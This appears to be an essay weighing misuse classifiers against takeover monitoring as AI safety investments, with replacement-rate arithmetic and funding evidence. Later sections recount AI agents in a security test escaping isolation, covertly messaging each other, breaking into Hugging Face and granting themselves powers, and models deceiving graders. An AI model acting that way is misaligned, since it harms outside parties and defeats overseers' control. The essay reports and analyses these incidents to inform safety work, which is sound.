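Suppose 20 novices a year make a serious attempt. Sixteen give up after 100 days and four after 300. With an AI that has no safeguards, each makes two useful requests a day. Safeguards add a day to each request, so a day's worth of help now takes three days. The four who spend 300 days get as far as they would have got in 100 without safeguards, and the other sixteen get as far as they would have got in 33.

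| | Chance of success after 100 days | Chance of success after 300 days | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 0.05% | 0.002 |
| Unprotected AI | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.028 |
| Protected AI | 0% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

The AI adds 0.026 expected attacks a year without safeguards and 0.002 with them. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people on average, the safeguards prevent 240 expected deaths a year, and the AI still causes 20. The developer can compare those 20 expected deaths with the limit it has set. All the numbers here are invented, and so is the assumption that 33 days with an unprotected AI would not be enough for anyone to succeed.

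A vendor's claim to detect 98% of attacks can't be put into this calculation, because the time an attacker loses depends on what happens after a detection. Clymer and colleagues assume that, besides running a filter, the developer trains the model to refuse, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, reports the worst cases to the police, and pays people who report jailbreaks. They also assume that the developer updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours to stop newly discovered attacks. A company that buys a guardrail product for its chatbot gets a classifier and perhaps regular updates, but most of the rest is up to the developer of the underlying model.

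The work also continues after release, when far more people can look for weaknesses. The developer keeps paying testers and recalculates the risk as they find new attacks. If the estimate is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody suddenly published a universal jailbreak. Novices still needed time to carry out their plans, so with the example numbers the risk took three months to exceed the limit, and a response within a month would be fast enough.

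The paper presents its calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people attempt such attacks each year or how long they persist, so experts would have to guess, and the result can't be more reliable than their guesses. The model also assumes that the AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. A developer can allow for this by choosing pessimistic numbers, but if all of them are too pessimistic, the calculation will show unacceptable risk from systems that are safe enough.

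The method works best for harms that require many answers over weeks or months, as building a biological weapon probably would for a novice. It is much harder to apply to cyberattacks, which are so varied that experts would struggle to write a representative set of requests. Some cyberattacks could also cause serious damage within days, so a month to respond would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave these faster threats as an open problem.

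## Whether the work would have been done anyway

Premise 3 is that others would have done most of the work that safety-motivated people do anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI deployed their weapons classifiers only two months apart. But if people who worry about catastrophic risk pushed for the classifiers at both companies, the short gap doesn't show what either company would have done without those people.

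The right comparison depends on who is deciding. An engineer considering a job can compare herself with the next-best applicant, but a foundation considering whether to stop funding misuse work entirely should ask what would happen if all the safety-motivated engineers left. If ten people can do each other's work, losing any one of them makes little difference, but the work may not get done if all ten leave.

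### Replaced at once, later or never

The replacement rate is the share of a piece of work's benefit that others would have supplied anyway. It is 100% if an equally good applicant would have taken the same job, and 0% if nobody would ever have done the work. Most cases are somewhere in between, because somebody would probably have done the work later.

Suppose a new classifier cuts the risk of catastrophic misuse from 1.0 to 0.4 units a month for 60 months. If nobody else would have built it, it prevents 0.6 × 60 = 36 units. If a company would have built the same thing 12 months later, the early version prevents only 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 units, because the risk would have fallen after that anyway. With an 80% chance that the company would have built it and a 20% chance that nobody would, the expected benefit is

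0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 36 = 12.96 units

So 36% of the full benefit remains, and the replacement rate is 64%. More than half of the 12.96 units come from the one-in-five chance that nobody else would have built the classifier. Someone who is fairly sure a company would have built it eventually, and so counts only the head start, would miss most of the value.

If p is the chance that someone else would have done the same work, d is how much later they would have done it, and T is how long the work stays useful, then the expected share of the work's value that would not have existed otherwise is 1 − p(1 − d/T). The table shows this share for work that stays useful for 60 months.

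| Chance that a company would have built it | 3 months later | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 24% | 36% | 52% |
| 95% | 10% | 24% | 43% |

The company's version might also be worse. If it would have cut the risk only to 0.6 units a month, the better classifier keeps an advantage of 0.2 units a month for the remaining 48 months, which raises the expected benefit to 20.64 units, or 57% of the total. The difference in quality is quite likely to matter for weapons classifiers, because a company can satisfy its customers with a filter that misses disguised questions.

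A high surviving share doesn't make work valuable. If new attacks made the classifier useless after 24 months, the share would rise from 36% to 60%, but the expected benefit would fall to 8.64 units. The calculation also treats every month as equally dangerous. If models become more dangerous each year, the first 12 months are the least important to protect, so a head start is worth less than the table shows.

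### Spending up to the point where it pays

In 2026, one effective altruist argued more generally that replacement rates are high because AI companies gain commercially from safety work, which improves their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. On this view, companies will keep funding safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on making their models more capable.

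Let B(S) be a company's commercial benefit from a total amount S of safety work, and r its return on an extra dollar of capability research. The company stops at the amount S* where

B′(S*) = r

If outsiders supply an amount x of the same work, the company only has to pay for S* − x, and the total is still S*. For example, a company that would have paid for ten projects pays for nine if a charity pays for the tenth, so the charity has in effect given the company the cost of one project.

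On this view, commercially useful safety work has roughly no counterfactual effect, whether it's done inside or outside a company. It might even do slight harm, because a talented person who takes a safety job for less than the company would otherwise have had to pay frees up money that the company will probably spend on racing its competitors. The writer doesn't think this harm is very important, since safety budgets are small, and adds that the savings are a benefit if the company can be trusted to use them well.

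The writer also does not conclude that safety jobs at AI companies are useless. People who care about preventing catastrophe may notice when a company is only covering up a problem, while others might be satisfied with a better score on a safety test. The writer thinks donors haven't lost much by ignoring the argument so far, because companies used to have few commercial reasons to do work relevant to existential risk. Those reasons became stronger after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

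The algebra only works if x, the amount of work outsiders do, is smaller than S*, the amount the company would have paid for without them. Past that point the company can't cut its spending any further, so everything outsiders add is extra. Outsiders may pass this limit quickly with pathogen filters, since a company's owners would bear little of the harm from an attack and so have little reason to pay for the filters.

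Outside work can also lead a company to do more itself. If researchers publish a classifier that needs half as much computing power, a company may decide to run it on all its traffic rather than on one product. And if an independent test finds that a company's model gives detailed help to terrorists, the company has more to gain from fixing the model than it did before.

But a company may respond to better safety methods by taking bigger risks. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a formal model in which companies trade safety against performance. When a company is already somewhat cautious, a small improvement in safety methods can make it more reckless, and only a very large improvement is sure to make the outcome safer. Small improvements are more useful at companies that care little about safety, because they already push performance as far as they can. If that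 is right, a slightly better filter may do more good at a careless developer than at a careful one, provided the careless one can be persuaded to install it.

### Whether preventing small failures weakens regulation

The same writer described a second equilibrium that works like a thermostat. Visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work and stricter rules. Failures then become rarer, and people worry less again. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate given the failures people have seen, even if it falls far short of what other failures would require.

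Preventing a small, visible failure also prevents the reaction to it, so the world may end up no safer in the long run, even if no company would have done the work. The writer recommends work that doesn't hide warning signs, such as political advocacy, treaty verification, and ambitious alignment research that would only become useful later.

If hiding failures is a good reason to stop improving misuse classifiers, it is also a reason to delay takeover-relevant monitors, at least until AI systems become capable of taking over if uncontrolled. This is awkward for people who want to move from classifiers to monitors. The writer divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI systems are too weak to take over even without control measures. In the second, they could take over, but control measures would stop them. In the third, control measures no longer work. Ideally, the writer would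 keep these measures off during the first phase, so that incidents become large enough for outsiders to notice, and have them running by the second. A monitor that stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face would have prevented one of the most useful warnings so far. The writer does not know when the second phase will begin and says it could be soon.

There is some evidence that visible harm changes what companies do. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation, but by then the victims had already suffered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. An engineer who could have prevented this with an earlier filter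 would have needed very strong evidence of a later political benefit to justify withholding it.

Smaller warnings hadn't been enough either. People first found Grok removing women's clothing from pictures in May 2025, seven months before the scandal. The writer acknowledges that the thermostat can be slow and jerky, and that governments may do too little or too much. They also think the world might have been better prepared for pandemics after Covid-19 if well-funded groups had already been campaigning for it. If even a pandemic that killed millions wasn't enough to produce good policy without such campaigning, a minor chatbot scandal is unlikely to be.

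Rules that follow a scandal like Grok's also tend to deal with that kind of harm, not with biological weapons.

Pressure for better guardrails depends on failures that people can see, and with biological weapons there may be very few before a large one. If a model helps someone with one step of a plan, nobody else may ever find out. A classifier can make these failures visible. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. In this case, better detection gave governments and the public more reason to worry without anyone having to be hurt first.

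### What economists have found about displaced money

Economists have studied a similar question for decades. When a government or charity pays for research, companies may spend less of their own money, which economists call crowding out, or more, which they call crowding in.

Public and charitable funding for medical research seems to attract private funding. *Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research* (Sussex, Feng and colleagues, 2016) compared public, charitable and private spending in the UK across ten disease areas from 1982 to 2012. It found that an extra £1 from the government or charities was associated with an extra £0.83 to £1.07 of private research spending. About 44% of this came within a year, and the rest built up over decades. Counting only money, this is a replacement rate below zero.

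The result makes sense because a drug company can't sell a university's discovery about a disease. It has to develop and test a drug first, and the discovery makes that investment more attractive.

Government contracts and grants to companies have less consistent effects. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) collected 33 sets of results, a third of which showed public money replacing private money. Among the 19 results for individual firms or lines of business, nearly half showed this. They warned against treating these counts as conclusive because the programmes were too different.

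Part of the apparent crowding in may also come from higher pay. David and colleagues discuss the economist Austan Goolsbee's finding that public research spending in the United States significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers. A company may then spend more without getting any more research done. This is a serious concern for weapons classifiers, because few people know enough about both machine learning and virology. If a charity hires one of them away from Anthropic, it adds money to the field without adding an expert.

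Governments may also give money to industries that were about to grow anyway, which would make their grants look more effective than they were. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tried to avoid this by using predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on an industry's commercial prospects. In the 2019 version, they estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

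Broader summaries are less encouraging. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016), a statistical analysis of earlier evaluations, rejects the idea that subsidies crowd out private spending, but finds no evidence that they increase it much. According to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, about 40% to 45% of the estimates in existing reviews show either crowding out or no extra private spending.

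Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 charities and found that government grants reduced private donations by about 72% of the grants' value, so a $100,000 grant adds only about $28,000 to a charity's income. Most of the loss occurs because the charities do less fundraising. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* reports that the effect on fundraising is especially strong in organisations that rely heavily on grants. Similarly, a non-profit that tests AI models may stop looking for companies or governments that would pay for its work once a foundation covers its costs.

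None of these studies is about AI safety, and most measure spending rather than results, so we can't use them to estimate a replacement rate for a classifier. Medical research takes years to become a product, while an AI company can copy a published method within months. Drug companies can also patent what they build on public research, but no company can charge the rest of the world for lowering the risk of a pandemic.

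Even so, the research suggests that paying for a project a company has already planned is like a badly chosen subsidy, in that the company may simply keep the money. Publishing knowledge that companies can build on is more like public medical research, and may lead them to spend more. The equilibrium argument is therefore more convincing for an extra engineer on Anthropic's classifier team than for a university group that discovers why classifiers fail.

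Advocates of leaving misuse to companies also have to assume that companies would fill the gap. David and colleagues describe a survey of 25 companies that did energy research, in which an extra dollar from the government led to only six cents of extra private spending over two years. For each dollar the government cut, however, the companies cut 25 cents of their own spending in the first two years and another 19 cents in the third. This was a small survey in a different field, but it is a reason not to assume that companies will replace other funding whenever it is withdrawn.

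### Where nobody else is likely to do the work

Companies can't independently test their own products, however much they spend. When they hire outside testers, the companies usually still choose the questions and decide what to publish. They also have little reason to pay for a comparison in which they might come last.

The UK non-profit Tech Against Terrorism recently tested over 130 models with hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The standard was strict, since a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The test also didn't measure whether anyone could have acted on the answers. But it covered many developers besides Anthropic and OpenAI, and it suggests that commercial pressure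 hasn't yet led most of them to build reliable safeguards.

Funding for tests may soon be less scarce. In late 2026, the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons. It will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If a small charity offered the same tests to those two companies, the lab might have done them anyway. But the lab also has to fund medical research, and companies that provide up to two-thirds of its budget may have some influence over what it examines. Tests of other developers are probably harder to replace.

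Expert-labelled data on weapons is another possible gap. The largest developers can pay virologists to write and check examples, so a collection made for one of them might be redundant within months. A smaller developer may never make its own, because it can't afford the experts or doesn't know whom to trust. Large developers are also unlikely to share their data freely, since attackers would learn from it what the classifiers look for. A trusted organisation could lend one collection to many developers under strict security, or test their classifiers on it without showing them the examples. Each company would probably prefer that somebody else paid for this.

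Published methods have the same advantage. Suppose the leading developer would otherwise have invented a method three months later and kept it secret, while a slower developer would have invented it two years later. If the chance of replacement is 95% in both cases, 10% of the benefit remains at the leader and 43% at the slower company. So the same paper could be almost redundant at the company that published it and quite valuable elsewhere. The equilibrium argument also counts against publishing, because every company that uses the method saves money. But a developer that wasn't planning to build a weapons classifier saves nothing when it gets instructions for one.

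Small online platforms also struggle to pay for protection. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reported that the non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) launched in Paris with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. Its tools Coop and Osprey help teams find harmful content, decide which cases are urgent and respond to them. ROOST (2025) presented them as an alternative to expensive business software or complex in-house systems.

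ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, released in 2026, focuses on child safety, where the best tools had long been "locked inside the largest platforms". Large platforms had paid for good tools, but this hadn't made them available to anyone else. In *T&S Across the Fediverse*, Blaede (2026) describes similar difficulties for small teams on the fediverse, a network of independently run sites that can exchange posts.

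The tools are free, but using them takes time and skill. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* warns that platforms may struggle to connect them to their existing systems and have to write their own moderation rules. Helping small platforms with this work may therefore be harder to replace than releasing another classifier.

WildGuard, which outscored Llama Guard 3 on specialist prompts, comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, so non-profits can improve on what companies give away. But companies keep releasing free classifiers. ROOST's model community has added free safety models from Roblox and from Mistral, a French AI developer, according to announcements that appear alongside ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*. A new free model for general moderation may therefore soon have a free commercial competitor.

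Most of this work does a lot of good but has little to do with catastrophic misuse. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for adding staff to the leading developers' own classifier teams and for releasing general moderation models. It is much less plausible for independent tests of weapons safeguards and for bringing those safeguards to companies that have none.

### Filters that users can remove

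Even classifier work that nobody else would have done can't achieve much if attackers can avoid the classifiers. The user of an open-weight model can switch off its filters and change the model itself, and the developer can't ban an account or see what people ask. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) interviews Steph Guerra, whose team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial.

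In the Tech Against Terrorism test, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones when their safeguards were intact. Versions stripped of their safeguards failed every time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 in a stripped version. Better safety training by Meta would have raised the original model's already high score, but might not have raised the stripped version's.

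How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found an average gap of four months in general capability from January to May 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that applied to Epoch's general figure, open-weight models would be nearly eight months behind.

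Suppose, in the earlier example, that an open-weight model becomes as dangerous as the protected one after eight months. Some attackers then switch to it, and the classifier no longer affects them.

| Share of the risk that moves to the open-weight model | Benefit if nobody else would have built the classifier | Expected benefit after allowing for replacement | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
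| None | 36 units | 12.96 units | 36% |
| Half | 20.4 units | 8.88 units | 44% |
| All | 4.8 units | 4.8 units | 100% |

In the last row, the replacement rate is zero because the company's own version would have arrived after everyone had left. None of the work's benefit would have happened otherwise, but that benefit is the smallest of the three. A researcher who looked only for problems that others were ignoring would therefore choose the least useful work.

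The last row is probably too pessimistic. Many attackers have little technical skill and may keep using a familiar chatbot even when a less protected model exists. Developers also keep releasing more capable closed models. If each new model can help with some misuse that no open-weight model can yet help with, its classifier can reduce that misuse for a few months, until open-weight models catch up. A classifier that adapts quickly to new models is therefore more useful than one that takes a year to build.

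Persuading developers to keep their models closed would protect more, but it would have drawbacks. In July 2026, over 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, which they said help defenders find and fix weaknesses. For example, CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on Claude models misclassified its investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it.

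Closed models without good filters pose a similar problem, except that their developers could still add them. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try dozens of other services, so improving the best-protected model may only change which service the attacker uses. The same work could prevent more harm at a developer that has no weapons classifier, if that developer agrees to use the results.

Researchers are also trying to make safeguards in open-weight models hard for users to remove. Guerra says it is unclear whether this will ever succeed. RAND's strategy therefore combines filters with restricting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond to an attack and trace who was responsible. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence no matter which AI system the customer used to design it.

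## Who pays for monitoring against AI takeover

People who leave misuse to the market usually want to monitor the AI itself instead, because they think nobody else will pay for that (premise 4). In 2024, the leading companies' published research seemed to confirm this. But by late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were monitoring much of what their own agents did, and investors had put about $100 million into five start-ups that control the agents other companies use. The premise now holds only in part, because many buyers want to stop an agent that openly breaks a rule, but few pay to catch an AI that hides what it is doing.

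### What the monitor has to catch

Unauthorised access is the easiest thing to look for. An agent that makes itself an administrator of the computers it runs on has to act without permission, and this usually leaves a record.

Sabotage is harder to spot because the agent may have permission for every step. Suppose a developer asks an agent to test whether the next model is safe, and the agent reports good results for tests it never ran. The agent was allowed to write a report, so the monitor would have to compare the report with what the agent did.

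Deception about the AI's aims is even harder to detect. An agent that is waiting for a better opportunity might do exactly the same work as an honest one for months. The monitor then has only the agent's notes and the model's internal activity to go on, and nobody knows how far to trust either. Agents can also work together, so a monitor that looks at one agent at a time may miss a plan spread across many of them.

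Much of this monitoring has to happen inside the company that develops the AI. Developers train and test new models without some of the safeguards they add for customers, and they use unreleased models to write their own software. An AI trying to copy itself or influence how its successor is trained would have far better opportunities there than as a retailer's chatbot.

### Why customers don't notice a missing monitor

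A developer's products work the same whether or not it monitors its internal agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company and then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of this affected customer data or how the company's products worked. A customer who judged OpenAI only by its service would have had no reason to complain.

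The developer may not notice either. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The earliest case was in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic started searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and might not have looked until much later without that disclosure.

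But missing misuse filters can go unnoticed too. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Customers evidently hadn't forced the company to find that either. Customers can't see a monitor, but that alone doesn't make monitoring more neglected than weapons classifiers.

Outsiders can test a misuse filter by sending dangerous questions to the product, as Tech Against Terrorism did, but they can't test a monitor on a developer's internal agents unless the developer gives them access. A journalist or a charity can therefore embarrass a company over its filters much more easily than over its monitors.

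### What the leading companies published up to 2024

The clearest evidence of neglect is now more than two years old. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

| Research area | Papers | Share |
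|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Understanding how models work inside | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safer designs, removing dangerous knowledge, and deliberately misaligned test models | 5 | 6% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
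| Controlling AIs that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Research on controlling AIs comes closest to monitoring against takeover. It aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it tries to, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check the first model's code for hidden flaws. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly took this approach, by Greenblatt and others outside the three companies.

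The count of ten papers to none isn't decisive, because its categories don't match the two sides of this argument. Robustness includes making a driverless car recognise an unfamiliar stop sign, which has nothing to do with misuse. Honesty includes checking a model's chain of thought and detecting lies, and a monitor needs both. The count also leaves out the companies' unpublished work. They may withhold robustness research because attackers could learn from it, but they may also monitor their own agents without writing a paper about it.

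Delaney and colleagues therefore asked what each company would gain from the different kinds of research. Here are their answers for robustness and control.

| Possible gain | Robustness | Controlling AIs that may be misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Avoids embarrassing failures, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users | Impresses mainly experts, and might suggest that the company's models have bad intentions |
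| Regulation | Helps where reliability is essential, as in surgical robots | No relevant law or plan for one that they knew of |
| Usefulness | Lets companies use AI for higher-stakes work | Only lets companies use models they couldn't otherwise trust |

They found nothing about control that conflicted with the companies' interests. They expected companies, which had been ignoring it, to do more of it if outside researchers showed that it was promising.

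That forecast has held up well, and the incentives have become stronger. Laws in California and the EU now name loss of control. The gain in the last cell of the table is also much bigger than it was in 2024. When models mostly answered questions, a developer lost little by not trusting them with its computers. Now that agents write much of their software, developers benefit greatly from being able to use models they can't fully trust.

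### How many people worked on it in 2025

Staff estimates also suggest a gap, though a less certain one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) estimates that over 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person working full time) worked on safeguards such as classifiers. The table adds four entries from the same review that cover parts of monitoring.

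| Entry in the review | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Safeguards around a model, such as classifiers and monitors | Over 100 |
| Recognising concepts inside a model, partly to monitor it | 50 to 100 |
| Monitoring chains of thought | 10 to 100 |
| Detecting lies and deception | 10 to 50 |
| Control | 5 to 50 |

Depending on which rows are compared, the review could support the claim that safeguards had more staff than monitoring, or the reverse. Comparing only the first and last rows gives at least twice as many people on safeguards, and perhaps twenty times as many. But the four monitoring entries total between 75 and 300 FTEs if nobody is counted in more than one, which could put monitoring ahead.

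The categories also overlap. The review's definition of safeguards includes monitors and "other harmful model behaviors", so some of the 100 were already working on the AI's own behavior. One of the five papers it lists is about monitoring how AI systems use computers.

None of the five papers presents a commercial guardrail product, and the review apparently doesn't count staff at companies like Lakera. Counting them would make misuse work look better staffed, but many of them work on leaked data and prompt injection, not weapons.

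*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) acknowledges that it is rough. It was written by people who aren't specialists in most of the topics and who spent only about two hours on each entry. A range of 10 to 100 effectively means that they don't know.

By another estimate, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. If so, between 1% and 8% of them worked on control. These figures are going out of date quickly, as AI safety research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, though it isn't clear how many will find jobs in the field or what they will work on. The bigger change in 2026 was in the developers' own work.

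### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a secret text as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI left out safeguards that its customer products have, to find out what the models were capable of.

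Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. Stuck agents began leaving each other messages in an internal software store, and found a way from there to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Most of them already had the secret text, but they wrongly believed OpenAI would also check how they had got it.

The agents were only trying to pass a test, but they got around controls, gave themselves powers nobody had granted and cooperated without permission. A misaligned AI trying to take over the world would need to do the same things. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

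OpenAI had several chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June, and the rest comes from OpenAI's own account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after agents overload the software store, but the people in charge don't realise that the agents are communicating |
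| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its own agents were responsible |

The first warning came about six weeks before the break-in. People had seen the behaviour, but the information didn't reach those who could have stopped the tests, so better software alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Effective monitoring also requires staff who understand an alert and have the authority to act on it, and they may cost more than the software.

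OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This result is less impressive than it sounds because OpenAI had improved the monitors after the incident, specifically to recognise what the agents had done.

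It was also an easy case, because a monitor that can read the agents' notes doesn't have to infer much. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Others refused to take part because they thought it was wrong.

The incident also involved risks from AI systems interacting with each other, which Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to keep neglecting, partly because nobody would know whom to blame. Here the blame was clear because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. The incentive to prevent such incidents may be much weaker when one company's agent causes another company's agent to misbehave.

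### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, use tools. It also requires monitoring whenever its newer and stronger Astra models use tools in ordinary work. The eventual goal, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools.

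The monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. A monitor meant to guard against AI takeover should look for almost the same things. OpenAI also checks more closely which tools the agents use and what they do with them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

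The most severe alerts reach staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

Suppose OpenAI ran 100,000 agent sessions a day, and its monitor wrongly raised a severe alert in one of every 10,000. Staff would get ten false alarms a day and could spend half an hour on each. If the rate were ten times higher, they would get a hundred a day and might soon start to treat every alert as false. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to pay for more accurate monitors as well as more of them.

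OpenAI hasn't published what all this costs. It says it is using significantly more computing power for monitoring and has moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Not all of this is spending on monitors, but delaying its most important product to make its agents safer clearly costs OpenAI money.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company started a company-wide security effort in early April, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. It reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from training models to helping with safeguards and security.

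That is three times the highest estimate for everyone who worked on control in 2025, but the two numbers measure different things. Most of the effort went into measures such as reducing the number of accounts with access to the models' parameters and blocking outgoing network traffic. These make it harder for an AI to escape, but Anthropic also wanted to keep out human thieves, since its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers. The transfer was also temporary, and by early summer most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

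The 150 engineers are therefore weak evidence about spending on monitors, but better evidence that a developer can act quickly once it decides its business is at risk. Ordinary engineers could do much of the work, so Anthropic didn't need to train 150 specialists in AI takeover.

Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents, but says that this monitoring missed its tests, especially those that other organisations ran for it. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Since the incidents, it has built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape from a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also now checks most other internal use of its most advanced agents, but only afterwards.

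Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity throughout each test. A small research group that wants early access may therefore have to buy or build a monitor, which makes outside testers potential customers alongside developers.

### How well the developers' monitors work

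Companies may pay for monitors that work poorly. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) quotes Greenblatt, whose organisation investigated the incident with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He said that AI-generated analysis was "often missing key details, wrong", overconfident or hard to understand. The article concludes that having one AI read another's chain of thought may not be a particularly good defence, although OpenAI and many other companies plan to rely on it.

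The monitors don't need to be very good to be useful, because an alert that misdescribes an attack can still prompt someone to investigate. But people can also ignore a correct alert. Anthropic used automatic checks to find training tasks that rewarded cheating, and later discovered that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings.

Tests before release haven't solved the problem either. Anthropic acknowledged in its later assessment of the incidents that its audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. Nobody yet sells a reliable method, so a developer can't just buy a solution.

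OpenAI's evidence also comes from models that, according to its technical report, were highly explicit in writing about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders. A monitor's success in catching these models may be little evidence that it would catch a model whose notes look innocent. Developers have a commercial reason to study that case, but it is weaker because they are under most pressure to prevent incidents like the last one.

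How much AI companies spend on monitoring will also depend on how dangerous they think their models are. According to the blog post on its Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, but only from "very low" to "low". Someone who thinks the risk is high should expect Anthropic to spend too little, even if it acts sensibly on its own estimate.

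### Start-ups that control other companies' agents

Most companies that use agents didn't develop the models behind them. They can't retrain a model or examine its internal activity, but they can control what it is able to do on their computers. In 2026, investors backed several start-ups that sell this kind of control.

| Start-up | Latest funding round | What its product checks |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | $50 million | Whether add-ons and instructions are malicious before they reach an agent |
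| Rein Security | $25 million | What an agent is doing, with controls that can stop harmful actions |
| NeuralTrust | $20 million | Which agents a company has and what they may do |
| Pretxt | $5 million | Whether an agent is following the company's rules |
| Kontext | $4 million | Whether an action fits the agent's identity, its task and the company's policy |

These five rounds total $104 million, which is roughly comparable to the guardrail start-ups' funding. CalypsoAI raised over $40 million in the seven years before its sale, while AIR raised $50 million within six months of its founding, according to Under30CEO. The total is not spending on research, for the same reasons as with the guardrail start-ups.

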